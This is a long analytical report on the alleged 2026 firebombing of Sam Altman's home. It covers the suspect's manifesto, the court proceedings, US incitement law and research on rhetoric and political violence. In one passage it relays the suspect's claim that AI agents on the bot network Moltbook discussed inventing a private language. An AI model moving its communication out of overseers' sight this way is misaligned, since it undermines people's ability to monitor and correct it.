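The document police found when they arrested the accused man has three parts, according to Villalobos. The first, "Your Last Warning", refers to an attempt on Altman's life and contains the list of names. The second concerns "our impending extinction". The third is a letter urging Altman, if he survived, to take his survival as a divine sign and reform. Villalobos wrote that the accused man also appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college on the day of the fire.

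In the first part, Moreno-Gama reasoned that someone who urges others to commit crimes must commit one first to prove he is sincere. The critics who called peaceful doomers cowards after the fire made a similar assumption. Nobody has shown where Moreno-Gama got the idea, and he could easily have come up with it himself.

The FBI's summary of the second part is one sentence long, and the complaint doesn't name any writer or group as an influence on him. Some commentary has used his public Substack essay instead. RealClearMarkets says that his "manifesto" quotes Amodei, but the quotations in its article are in that essay, and RealClearMarkets also notes that the FBI hasn't released the manifesto.

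### Weiss-Blatt's reading and PauseAI's answer

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has made the most developed case that the movement's rhetoric radicalized him. In *‘Existential risk’*, she attributed his radicalization to talk of "AI existential risk", not to worries about jobs or the environment. The interview supports her on this, because when Mills offered him a choice between fears of a disrupted economy, an AI dictatorship, and extinction, he chose extinction without hesitation.

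Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. As an example, she cited a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to understand how little time may be left, though she accepted that Elmore never advocates violence in it. She also thought people should have treated the November 2025 lockdown of OpenAI's offices as a warning.

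Her reading fits the order of events. He watched the videos, joined a group, grew impatient, wrote increasingly dark essays and then, prosecutors say, drove to California. It doesn't explain the last step, which almost nobody else who heard the warnings has taken. Her claim is also hard to disprove, because the phrase "even without explicit calls for violence" lets it fit any violent person who had heard the warnings.

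PauseAI replied that the accused man was barely involved with the group. It argued that groups like it make violence less likely, because without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, told Goldman that organizing gives people "something other than violence to do".

His case complicates that argument. His mother directed him toward an organization because his worry was becoming a problem, which is the situation PauseAI says it exists for, and it wasn't enough. PauseAI can fairly reply that he never took up what it offered. He posted every three weeks and attended nothing, which makes him much closer to an isolated reader than to a committed member. That also counts against the idea that other activists urged him on.

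### The defense's account and the court case

At his first hearing, on 14 April, the public defender Diamond Ward gave a different explanation, saying that the accused man had been in an acute mental health crisis and had a history of autism and mental illness. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) also quoted a statement from his parents, who said he had recently been ill and that they had been trying to get him effective treatment. The recent illness could matter a great deal, but autism doesn't explain much here, since it isn't psychosis and very few autistic people attack anyone.

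He pleaded not guilty on 5 May. According to the Associated Press (2026), Ward said afterwards that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, and that his actions came from a crisis, not from any desire to harm. The judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation.

Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* described a bail hearing later that spring. Ward said at the hearing that the accused man had sought treatment for problems including psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, complained that the defense had blacked out most of the doctor's report it handed over. Ward answered that the prosecution wasn't entitled to the rest until 30 days before trial.

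Trevisan also argued that the accused man had planned for weeks and had brought a gun and ammunition from Texas. Judge Kenneth Wine said the man might well be seriously ill, but kept him in jail to protect the public.

Planning doesn't rule out psychosis, because a person can prepare carefully to act on a delusion. Mills's impression of him in January as "an earnest, cogent 19-year-old" doesn't count against the defense either, because Mills isn't a doctor and the interview took place before the visits to the psychiatrist began. But the public has only the lawyers' account of what the doctors found.

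In June, his lawyers were seeking mental health diversion, a California procedure that lets a judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. ABC7 San Francisco reported that the court heard at a hearing on 8 July that he had a qualifying diagnosis, but the defense said it wasn't pursuing diversion for now. The diversion law covers most disorders in the standard psychiatric manual, so a qualifying diagnosis doesn't show that he was psychotic on 10 April.

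A judge was to decide at the August preliminary hearing whether there was enough evidence for a trial, but no report of the hearing has surfaced. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a trial date or a verdict in either the state or the federal case.

There has also been no recent news of the police search for a possible associate, a woman who phoned the accused man's San Francisco hotel. According to Maxwell, she called on 8 April to ask for a late checkout. The accused man spent that night in Redding, in the far north of California, and returned the next day. The authorities haven't explained the trip. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the woman may have been doing him a favor. But if she knew of a plan, she might be able to say more about his reasons than anyone who has commented so far.

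### Rhetoric, temperament or illness

The warnings could have convinced Moreno-Gama that AI would kill everyone, and they could also have made him willing to use violence. There is good evidence that they convinced him. He said in January that the arguments of Yudkowsky and others "really got me into it", and he had no obvious reason to lie. People are often wrong about what persuaded them, but his essay also repeats those arguments and recommends the book.

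The evidence for the second is weak. None of the three people he named had urged him to attack anyone, according to the public record. He also gave a practical reason against violence months after he had accepted their warnings. Something seems to have changed between late January and April, and by then he had been hearing the warnings for years.

Perhaps he sought out rhetoric that suited him. He had argued online since childhood, moved from one political enthusiasm to another, and took his username, a version of "Butlerian Jihad", from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He might have found another cause if he had never heard of AI risk. But nobody has reported that his earlier enthusiasms led to threats or violence. He also said he had hoped Yudkowsky was wrong, though converts to many causes describe themselves as reluctant.

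Illness is a good candidate for what changed between the interview and the fire. The treatment Ward described began in February, and the planning Trevisan described took place over some weeks before April, so both fall in or near that period. But illness probably doesn't explain why he feared extinction. He joined PauseAI in 2024, and unless he had been ill for much longer than his family and lawyers have suggested, he already had that fear when he was well. If so, illness may have led him to plan violence because of a belief he already held.

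News about AI is another possible explanation for the timing. In February he revised his essay to say that AI was advancing faster than he had thought. In notes at the end, he claimed that Anthropic's Claude was writing all its own code and that AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, had discussed inventing a private language. He thought the runaway progress he feared was beginning. A healthy person who believed that might also have lost hope in petitions.

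Some of the evidence that would separate these explanations probably exists. His viewing history and private messages would show whether anybody in the movement encouraged him and whether he was interested in violence before he was interested in AI. If he was, that would suggest he went looking for a cause. Medical records could date his first symptoms, and if they came before the videos, the case for illness as the common cause would be much stronger. It would also matter whether he thought, while ill, that an AI was speaking to him or had followed a published argument to a conclusion its author rejects. His mother watched the whole thing happen and may know more than these records show.

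A trial might not reveal much about what influenced him. To prove attempted murder, prosecutors have to show that he intended to kill, but they don't have to show who persuaded him that AI was dangerous. The defense would rather focus on his illness than on what he read.

On the present evidence, Yudkowsky's arguments probably helped convince the accused man that AI would end humanity, and that belief probably explains why an AI company was the alleged target. Why he would have turned to violence is still unknown.

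### Whether he read the *Time* essay

Nothing public shows that Moreno-Gama read Yudkowsky's *Time* essay. He doesn't mention it, or airstrikes, in the published interview or in his essay on AI risk. His comments about Yudkowsky referred to videos, and the work he recommended was the 2025 book.

Critics have sometimes implied a connection without showing one. RealClearMarkets says that Moreno-Gama became a crusader after reading AI critics like Yudkowsky, and then quotes a line from *Time* about everyone on Earth dying. It doesn't say that he had read that line. Tan mentions the airstrikes among other examples of alarming rhetoric and concludes that a 20-year-old "took those words at face value", but offers no evidence that Moreno-Gama had seen those words.

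His demands resemble the ones in *Time*: a halt to new data centers, supervision of existing ones and a deal with China. But he could also have picked these up from the book, the videos or PauseAI, and he left out the part about enforcing the deal by military force. If he had taken the sentence about airstrikes as permission, his own writing would have been the natural place to say so, and the unreleased pages of "Your Last Warning" may still show that he did. So far, the only real act of violence he has publicly discussed is the killing of the UnitedHealthcare executive, and he was interested in how many people excused it.

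## What counts as incitement, and what research says about speech and violence

Sriram Krishnan said doomers had "helped incite" the fire at Altman's house, and Marc Andreessen argued that people who preach an apocalypse are legally responsible for what their followers do. A US court would judge those accusations by a test from a 1969 case about the Ku Klux Klan.

### The test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*

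Clarence Brandenburg, a Klan leader, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on a farm. The cameraman filmed twelve hooded figures, some armed, burning a cross. In a speech, Brandenburg said that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court went on suppressing white people, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

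The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and "likely to incite or produce such action".

Prosecutors have to prove every part of this test. The speaker must be urging something unlawful. "Directed to" means he must intend to bring the crime about, so it isn't enough that he should have foreseen it. The crime must be imminent, which rules out a call to act someday. It must also be likely, so an appeal to an indifferent crowd doesn't count.

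The Court also repeated an older distinction between teaching in the abstract that violence is morally necessary, which the Constitution protects, and "preparing a group for violent action". A person may therefore publish an essay arguing that violence is justified. Yudkowsky has published an essay arguing against violence.

The Rochester Institute of Technology commentary *Brandenburg v. Ohio* attributes the outcome to the Klan leader's conditional wording, since "might have to be taken" falls short of telling anyone to act. That is a fair reading of the speech, but the Court ruled on the broader ground that Ohio's law punished advocacy of every kind without distinguishing it from incitement.

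Justice William Douglas agreed with the result but wanted to abandon the looser tests that judges had used before. In 1951 the Court had upheld the convictions of Communist leaders after weighing the gravity of an evil, "discounted by its improbability", against the harm to free speech. Some arguments about AI similarly hold that a small chance of an enormous harm justifies a drastic step. Under the 1951 formula, a judge might silence Yudkowsky because one reader in ten million could turn violent, or might silence people who call AI safe if the judge shared Yudkowsky's fears.

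### A remark about a street, and a boycott

In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Indiana couldn't punish Gregory Hess for a remark at an antiwar demonstration merely because his words had a "tendency to lead to violence". In May 1970, as a sheriff was clearing demonstrators from a street at Indiana University, Hess stood near the curb and said loudly, with an obscenity, that they would take the street "later", or perhaps "again". Indiana's courts found that he had meant to stir up the crowd and was likely to succeed. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that he had at worst advocated "illegal action at some indefinite future time" and that he hadn't addressed any particular person or group.

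Justice William Rehnquist and two colleagues dissented. Rehnquist thought that a man who shouts at a crowd about retaking a street may well be urging it to do so soon. His reading was reasonable, and a close case can depend on how a judge reads one sentence. But Hess was at least speaking to a crowd that could have acted on his words within a minute.

Andreessen's claim about followers has more to do with *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), a civil case. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand equal treatment. A few people used violence or threats to enforce the boycott. The merchants sued, and a Mississippi judge held nearly all the defendants liable for seven years of lost business. Those held liable included Charles Evers, an official of the civil rights organization NAACP, who had spoken of breaking the necks of people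 who ignored the boycott.

The justices reversed the judgment. They listed three ways in which Evers could have been liable for somebody else's violence:

- He authorized, directed or ratified it.
- His speeches were likely to incite lawless action, and such action followed within a reasonable time.
- The speeches were evidence that he had given more specific instructions elsewhere.

None of these applied. Almost all the violence in 1966 came weeks or months after Evers's speech that April, and the Mississippi judge had found none after his speeches in 1969. But the U.S. Supreme Court said that if violence had followed the talk of broken necks, it would have raised "a substantial question" about his liability, so an advocate with a good cause isn't immune.

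It also refused to hold people liable for belonging to a group in which others were violent, unless the group itself had unlawful goals and the member intended to further them. People have no legal duty to disown someone else's violence unless they would have been liable for it anyway. The accused man's posts on PauseAI's Discord server therefore don't make PauseAI liable, and its legal position would have been the same if it had said nothing after the fire.

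### Where the airstrike sentence and the book title fall

Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes does advocate the use of force, as he accepted within days of publishing it, but a prosecution would fail on the rest of the test. He was writing about what governments should do, and nothing suggests that he was trying to get readers to commit crimes. The strike he described was also remote, since it depended on an agreement that didn't exist. "Later" was too indefinite in Hess's case, and this is far more so. As for likelihood, the fire came three years after the essay, and nobody has shown that the accused man read it.

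"Lawless action" is the only part of the test that gives critics much of an argument. Bombing a country that never joined the treaty might break international law, and in that sense Yudkowsky may have recommended something unlawful. But a judge would have to greatly extend a rule about crimes and riots to cover a proposal about air forces, and the prosecution would still lose on imminence. The extended rule would also cover everyone who wrote in favor of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many lawyers thought illegal.

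The Brandenburg test applies to advocacy, and the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't advocate anything. It is conditional, like Brandenburg's remark about "revengeance", but he was talking about what his own side might do to its enemies, while the title predicts what a machine would do to everyone. To see the title as a reason for violence, a reader has to add beliefs about who is to blame and what would help, and some readers may. A prosecutor who relied on that would be arguing that the title has a tendency to lead to violence, an argument the Supreme Court rejected in *Hess v. Indiana*.

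Other people's words came closer to incitement. The post taunting Holly Elmore for not bombing a data center, which Mowshowitz reprinted, ended "go make it happen". Unlike anything in *Time*, it told a particular person to commit a crime and didn't mention waiting. It still wasn't incitement, because the writer was mocking her and she was never likely to do it. "Your Last Warning", which the accused man allegedly wrote, may be a stronger candidate because its writer presented himself as urging others to commit crimes.

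Based on what is publicly known, Krishnan's word "incite" can be accurate only in its everyday sense, and Andreessen's claim about legal responsibility has no basis in US law. This legal protection does little to vindicate Yudkowsky, because the same rule protected a Klansman's speech.

### Stochastic terrorism

Critics who want to blame speech that falls short of the legal test often call it "stochastic terrorism." "Stochastic" means random. Risk modelers used the phrase in the early 2000s for the mathematics of predicting attacks. An anonymous writer on the political website Daily Kos seems to have given it its present meaning in January 2011, days after a gunman in Arizona killed six people and wounded Representative Gabrielle Giffords.

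The claim is that if someone with a large enough audience keeps describing a person or group as a menace, sooner or later a member of that audience will attack, even though nearly everyone else does nothing. Nobody can predict who will attack or when, but the speaker can know that someone probably will. Because the speaker never orders an attack, he can always deny having wanted one.

After the fire, Tenobrus, a pseudonymous commentator on X, objected to the idea of stochastic terrorism in a post that Mowshowitz reprinted. Tenobrus called the term "unfalsifiable" and complained that people use it to tie their opponents' speech to unrelated acts. As examples, Tenobrus said that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had accused Republicans of stochastic terrorism for criticizing her, and that the right had accused people protesting against ICE, the immigration agency, of the same thing. Tenobrus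 said people were now accusing AI safety advocates and journalists who had written critically about Altman.

Someone called Kitten replied, "who will rid me of this troublesome priest". Henry II of England supposedly said something like this in 1170, before four of his knights murdered Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury. Tenobrus answered that Henry's words were different because they were straightforward incitement.

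That answer was too quick. If Henry said it, he gave no order, and he may only have been complaining. It sounds like incitement because he was a king, his listeners were armed men used to pleasing him, and everyone knew which priest he meant. If he had instead been a popular writer with a million readers he had never met, the case would look a lot like the ones Tenobrus dismisses. It's hard to say at what point between the two cases the remark stops sounding like incitement.

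Tenobrus is right about only part of the theory. Researchers have tested whether hostile speech makes people more willing to support violence. But they can hardly test whether a particular speech produced a particular attack. Under the theory, the attacker is unpredictable, so both an attack and ten years without one are consistent with it.

This can happen even when the theory is true. To use invented numbers, suppose a warning reaches 10 million people, each of whom already had a one in 100 million chance of attacking somebody, and doubles that chance. The expected number of attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so the most likely outcome is still that there is no attack. If one does occur, there is an even chance that it would have happened without the warning, and no trial could determine whether it would have.

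The term usually refers to speech that casts identifiable people as enemies, which would include calling Sam Altman a mass murderer. It fits much less well when someone forecasts that any superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, although an angry reader could still pick someone to blame.

### Cause, blame and liability

In his newsletter, the journalist Robert Wright distinguished between speech that makes a terrible act more likely, speech that makes the speaker morally responsible for the act, and speech that makes the speaker legally responsible. He thought it reasonable to argue that some speech about AI belongs in the first group, even if it is legal and perhaps morally defensible. But he wrote that speakers are "obviously" not morally responsible when their words provoke someone to do something the speakers don't espouse and didn't mean to encourage. He thought that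 holding speakers legally responsible for such acts would threaten the foundations of liberal democracy.

He had a practical reason for discussing causes without assigning blame. Conscientious people who learn that a phrase is dangerous can choose another one, but if every discussion of causes is also an accusation, they will spend it defending themselves.

Wright's claim about moral responsibility needed more support than the word "obviously". If a man gossiping with a drunk and furious friend mentions which bar the friend's rival is in, and a fight follows, most people would blame him a little, even if he didn't mean to encourage a fight and would hate to see one. Wright partly allows for this, since he also says that some constitutionally protected speech deserves moral condemnation. That is consistent with his claim about responsibility if the blame is for talking carelessly and not for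 the assault.

This is also the most charitable reading of John Alioto's complaint that Yudkowsky should have foreseen how people would misread his *Time* essay. The complaint would fail in court because incitement requires intent. Its moral force depends on how likely the harm was and what Yudkowsky would have lost by choosing other words. People who think he is right about extinction will consider that loss much greater than Alioto does.

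### Experiments with violent language

Nathan Kalmoe, then a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, ran three experiments before the 2010 midterm elections to test whether violent metaphors make people more willing to support violence. He randomly assigned people to read one of two versions of the text of political advertisements. A candidate might promise to "work hard" on the economy in the mild version and to "fight hard" in the other. No advertisement named an enemy. He then asked how much people agreed with statements such as one saying that "a few well-aimed bullets" could fix some of the problems citizens have with government.

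The first two experiments used national samples of 412 and 512 adults, and the third used 384 college students, according to the university's account, *Violent political rhetoric fuels violent attitudes* (Wadley, 2011). In the second experiment, the violent wording greatly increased support for political violence among aggressive young adults and had no significant effect on anyone else. In the third, aggressive students reacted the same way, whichever party the candidate belonged to. Kalmoe, who published the work in 2014, wrote that mild metaphors "multiply" support for political violence among aggressive citizens.

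People's existing aggressiveness seems to have mattered most. In Good Authority's *A surprising number of Americans endorse violence against the government. Here’s why* (2015), Kalmoe reported that people with the most aggressive personalities were 32 points more likely to support violence than people with the least aggressive ones. He assessed personality with statements like "given enough provocation, I may hit a person", so the figure reflects temperament rather than the effect of reading the word "fight".

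In comments summarized by Duck of Minerva, the political scientist John Sides noted that there seemed to be no effect in the population as a whole. The effect on aggressive people appeared stronger among men and among those under 40. The accused is a 20-year-old man, but nobody has published a measure of his temperament, and a great many young men would fit the description. Sides warned against drawing causal conclusions from probabilistic findings like these.

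If Kalmoe is right, his finding applies to nearly all political speech, since candidates routinely promise to fight for somebody. His experiments are a poor guide to the sentence about airstrikes, because it isn't a metaphor, and to the book's title, because it contains no language of combat.

Newer experiments have found weaker effects. *A populist incitement?* (2026) reports an experiment in Argentina, Czechia, Germany and Italy that tested whether a populist's attacks on opponents make the populist's supporters more favorable to violence. There was only marginal evidence that attacks in general do. Rude attacks seemed to go with slightly more support for violence, mainly for severe acts such as shooting opponents, but the researchers described their results as "not excessively strong".

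Approval of an actual killing may have a larger effect. When the UnitedHealthcare killing happened, researchers were re-interviewing 2,479 of the 3,100 American adults they had surveyed through YouGov that autumn. Support for violence against Republicans rose among Democrats after Luigi Mangione's arrest, according to PsyPost's *The folk hero narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats’ support for violence*. The researchers attributed the rise to the story, common online, of a vigilante fighting a corrupt industry. People who answered before the arrest may have differed in other ways from those who answered after it, since the groups were not randomly assigned. Still, the result is suggestive here, because the man accused in the Altman case had spoken of how many people excused Mangione. Mowshowitz found a similar mood in comments on an Instagram post about the fire, from members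 of the public with no connection to AI safety.

*Violent political rhetoric on Twitter* (Kim, 2023) tracked tweets that threatened political opponents around the 2020 election and found that they peaked in the days before the attack on the Capitol. The data reflects real events and real anger, but it can't show whether the tweets helped cause the riot or whether the same anger produced both.

Political leaders may also be able to reduce violent attitudes through what they say, according to evidence described in expert testimony prepared for the congressional investigation of the riot (Just Security, 2023). *Democratic Costs of Politicizing Violent Events*, a 2025 survey experiment with 1,358 people, found that when politicians use a violent event to attack their opponents, they weaken support for democratic norms and harm relations between the parties, but it found no spiral of violence.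 One survey question was whether people would stop someone from expressing political views in public, which is close to what some of Yudkowsky's critics wanted after the fire.

### Warnings without violent language

None of those experiments used a warning of catastrophe. No experiment seems to have tested the question in dispute, which is whether hearing that AI may kill everyone makes people more favorable to violence. Jordyn Abrams wrote in Tech Policy Press that an "increasingly dangerous narrative" around AI had led to violence, which was a reasonable guess but not yet established by the evidence.

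*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the study closest to this subject, tested which messages about AI would move 1,063 people to civic action. Messages about threats to jobs and children worked best, and messages about extinction worked worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that extinction messages did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the end of the world with their own lives.

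This finding counts against the claim that warnings of extinction are agitating the public. But the researchers measured ordinary political engagement. A message that bores nearly everybody could still strongly affect a few people, who may be unusual in other ways.

An experiment by James Piazza of Pennsylvania State University is a closer match in form because it tested an alarming claim, that an election had been stolen. He ran it online in September 2021 with 139 Republicans. Reading claims of fraud raised their support for political violence by about 18.6 percent, according to PsyPost's *Election fraud claims heighten support for violence among Republicans but not Democrats*. So an alarming claim can increase people's stated support for violence without using violent language.

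The sample was small, and the claim differs from Yudkowsky's because people who believe that an election was stolen already have someone to blame and have lost faith in voting. Yudkowsky tells people that private violence would fail and that law might work. A fairer comparison would be a version of his warning that also said politicians had been bought and nobody in government would listen. Some people do say this about politicians and AI, including some who aren't concerned about extinction.

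That difference probably matters. *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which intense anger tended to increase support for undemocratic practices only among people who felt that politicians didn't care what they thought. In Kalmoe's surveys, people who doubted that elections make the government pay attention were 12 points more supportive of violence than those most confident in elections. Both results favor Wright's suspicion that blocked political channels contributed to the attack, but they don't show that the accused man felt shut out.

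Research on apocalyptic belief suggests another route to violence. *Christian nationalism, apocalypticism, outgroup hate and support for political violence* (2026) examines why Christian nationalists are more likely to support political violence, using a survey of 1,300 white Americans. It proposes that they tend to expect an apocalypse, which makes them feel threatened, that the threat leads them to hate other groups, and that this hatred makes violence seem normal. These steps accounted for close to 70 percent of the link between Christian nationalist beliefs and support for violence.

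The survey questioned people only once, so it can't establish that the apocalyptic outlook came before the hatred. Its findings also may not apply to fear of AI, because Christian prophecy promises that the faithful will be saved, while predictions of extinction by a superintelligence offer no such promise. But if the proposed chain is roughly right, believing that the end is near leads to harm by making people hate someone. The accused man's essays fit that pattern uncomfortably well, as they combine predictions of extinction with contempt for Altman.

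Scott Clifford and his colleagues found something similar when they changed the usual survey question about violence against the other party. They asked people to think of the person they considered most harmful to America, then asked about aggressive or violent acts against that person. Only about 30 percent rejected every act on the list. Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* describes how people who reject political violence in general will make an exception for one particular figure.

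This is perhaps the best support research offers the movement's critics. A warning that persuades someone that AI will kill his family may also persuade him that the head of an AI company is the most harmful person in the country. Yudkowsky insists that the danger doesn't depend on any one builder, and a reader who also accepts that has less reason to draw this conclusion.

### From a survey answer to an attack

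Polls may overstate support for political violence, since people can say yes to a pollster without consequence. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2021), in *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence*, argued that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated the estimates. Ryan Kennedy of Ohio State University reached a similar conclusion in November 2025 by having an AI ask people follow-up questions about their answers. In one recent poll, 24 percent had said that violence is sometimes justified. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State's IDEA, reports that far fewer people endorsed it once the AI had asked them to explain. Some of those who first said yes presumably had in mind the American Revolution or a punch thrown in self-defense.

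Mowshowitz wrote after the fire that, given the polls, he could no longer say that most people definitively oppose violence against public figures. On this evidence, he was too pessimistic.

Trends in support for political violence don't match the fears of April 2026 either. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 8,000 adults. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the share who thought violence was justified in at least some circumstances rose slightly, but support for it and willingness to take part stayed largely stable. A newer preprint, listed on UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* page, reports that support had fallen by mid-2026. That survey took place after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in autumn 2025, and a few weeks or months after the fire at Altman's house.

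A fall in national support for political violence doesn't rule out that AI warnings contributed to the attacks, because most of the country has never paid attention to the warnings. Attitudes and acts are also only loosely connected. Threats against members of Congress rose by about half between 2024 and 2025, while survey answers barely changed. A handful of people could become much more dangerous while most people's opinions stayed the same.

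The main difficulty in applying this research to the San Francisco attacks is that an experiment with 500 people measures an average effect, or at best an average among the aggressive ones. If a warning made one listener in ten million willing to set fire to a house, researchers would need to test far more people than any of these studies did to find one such person, and he would have to answer honestly. Kalmoe's results make it plausible that the same words affect people very differently, but they don't identify who will act, and he never tested whether anybody did.

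## AI companies' own warnings and press coverage as other possible causes

Sam Altman gave one of the first explanations for the fire at his house when he pointed to press coverage. On the afternoon of 10 April he wrote on his blog that "words have power too" and that there had been "an incendiary article about me a few days ago". According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, somebody had told him the day before that the article came at a time of great anxiety about AI and put him in more danger. He had brushed this aside, but now he was awake in the middle of the night, angry, and "thinking that I have underestimated the power of words and narratives".

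Other people soon pointed to different possible causes, such as what AI companies had said about their own products or the money their executives spend on defeating regulation. Anyone who offers one of these explanations has to show that the statements or spending influenced Daniel Moreno-Gama, just as critics of the AI safety movement had to show that its warnings did.

### The *New Yorker* investigation

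Altman didn't name the article, but journalists took him to mean "Sam Altman May Control Our Future — Can He Be Trusted?", by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarized it on 6 April, four days before the fire. Farrow and Marantz had interviewed more than 100 people. According to Mother Jones (2026), most of them described Altman as manipulative and hungry for power. The article also drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later left to found rival companies.

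In much of his post, Altman seems to be replying to them. He apologized to people he had hurt, called himself "a flawed person", and admitted he had handled a conflict with OpenAI's previous board badly.

Mother Jones called Altman's link between the article and the attack "unsubstantiated", and it still is. But the magazine also took his request to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" as a sign that he thought such reporting was deliberately dishonest. That reading is a stretch, because he asked for "fewer explosions in fewer homes" in the same sentence and probably meant firebombs by "tactics".

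Feiner's *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*, in The Verge, reports that when someone on X criticized the word "incendiary", Altman replied that it was "a bad word choice and i wish i hadn't used it". He doesn't seem to have also taken back the suggestion that the article had made him less safe. That is a weaker claim than saying the article caused the fire, and it could be true, since a long and damning profile brings its subject to the attention of people who might wish him harm.

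No public evidence shows that the accused man read the article, and the dates make it an unlikely cause. The prosecutor said the man had planned for weeks, and by 8 April he was already staying at a hotel in San Francisco. A former OpenAI board member told *The New Yorker* that Altman had an almost "sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of his deceptions, but the accused man had already called the heads of AI companies probable sociopaths in an essay he published weeks earlier. The document police say he was carrying also listed other executives and investors, and a profile of Altman wouldn't explain why they were listed.

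Earlier coverage of Altman is a better candidate. Wright points out that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* had already portrayed him as slippery. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't explain the accused man's contempt for Altman, which might have come from news stories or online gossip. The letter urging Altman to reform also suggests that its writer had strong opinions about Altman's character. But nobody has shown what the accused man read about Altman, so this is only a plausible guess.

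### Printing details of the house

Critics also faulted *The San Francisco Standard* for publishing details of Altman's house in its coverage of the attacks, and Roon partly blamed such reports for the gunshot two days after the fire.

Reports of the fire can't have caused it, and no public evidence connects the gunshot to Altman. KQED reported that the District Attorney's office had no evidence that the two incidents were related.

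The complaint was still reasonable. Readers can understand the crime without knowing which house was attacked, and an imitator would need that information. Altman was worried about imitators and published a photo of his husband and child in the hope of dissuading "the next person". The case for publishing the *New Yorker* investigation is much stronger, because the public has good reason to want to know how the head of OpenAI treats the people meant to oversee him.

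### What AI executives had said about extinction

Casey Newton's column in Platformer took up Altman's plea to lower the temperature and asked who had raised it. He and others collected a long record of warnings from people who were building AI or soon would be:

- 2014: Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others the following year, said, "We are summoning the demon."
- 2015: Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The same year he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.
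- 2017: Musk called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization".
- 2023: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- 2025: Altman compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, and imagined scientists looking at their creation and asking, "what have we done?"
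- January 2026: Amodei wrote in a long essay on the risks of AI that "humanity needs to wake up".

Gizmodo added a remark from an interview in which Altman said that the bad outcome was "lights-out for all of us".

Newton argued that the public's dislike of AI "was not invented by journalists". He said the people building the systems had helped create it by saying for a decade that the technology was coming soon and dangerous, and the public had begun to believe them. He asked why anyone should be surprised if people "(non-violently) freak out". He added that none of this meant Altman deserved to be attacked. He also disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

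Some critics thought the executives had never fully meant their warnings. The *New Yorker* writer Kyle Chayka described a "self-serving paradox" in which the companies call their technology so dangerous that the public has to trust the few businesses developing it. Malik (2026), a technology writer and investor who quoted Chayka approvingly, thought the frightening language was mainly about money, writing that "Normal does not get funded."

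Newton, by contrast, thought the warnings were honest, and cited the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in old software as a sign that they were coming true. If he's right, it is hard to blame the executives for giving them, though they can still be criticized for continuing to build the technology and opposing laws to control it. If Malik is right, they frightened people for profit, which is much worse.

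The cynical explanation doesn't fit Altman's blog post very well, because he wrote it early in 2015, months before OpenAI existed, and so wasn't promoting its products. By 2023 the warnings were more useful to him. Gizmodo noted that he had paired the danger of a "misaligned superintelligent AGI" with the danger of an autocratic regime building one first, and had used such fears to argue that the United States should build the technology.

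The accused man certainly knew of some of these warnings, because he cited them in his essay on AI risk. No one has found nearly as strong evidence that he knew of the *New Yorker* article. He was much surer of extinction than the executives were, though, and he seems to have cited them to support a conclusion he had reached in some other way.

The companies' warnings may still have mattered. He said he had waited for somebody to refute Yudkowsky, and it must have been harder to expect a refutation when the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a statement about extinction. Their warnings could also have given him someone to blame, since building something after saying publicly that it could kill everyone seems much worse than foolishly building it without realizing the danger. His essay doesn't quite make this argument, however.

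### Chris Lehane's complaint about "doomers"

Within a week of the fire, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told *The San Francisco Standard* that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Malik read this as an old political operative blaming doomers to protect his employer.

Lehane sounds more balanced in the longer quotations in Fortune's *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026). He criticized both the doomers, with their "very, very negative and dark view of humanity", and the people who promise that everybody will live by the beach and paint watercolors. He complained about extreme predictions that hadn't come true, and said that OpenAI and the rest of the industry had to explain much better how AI would benefit people and their families.

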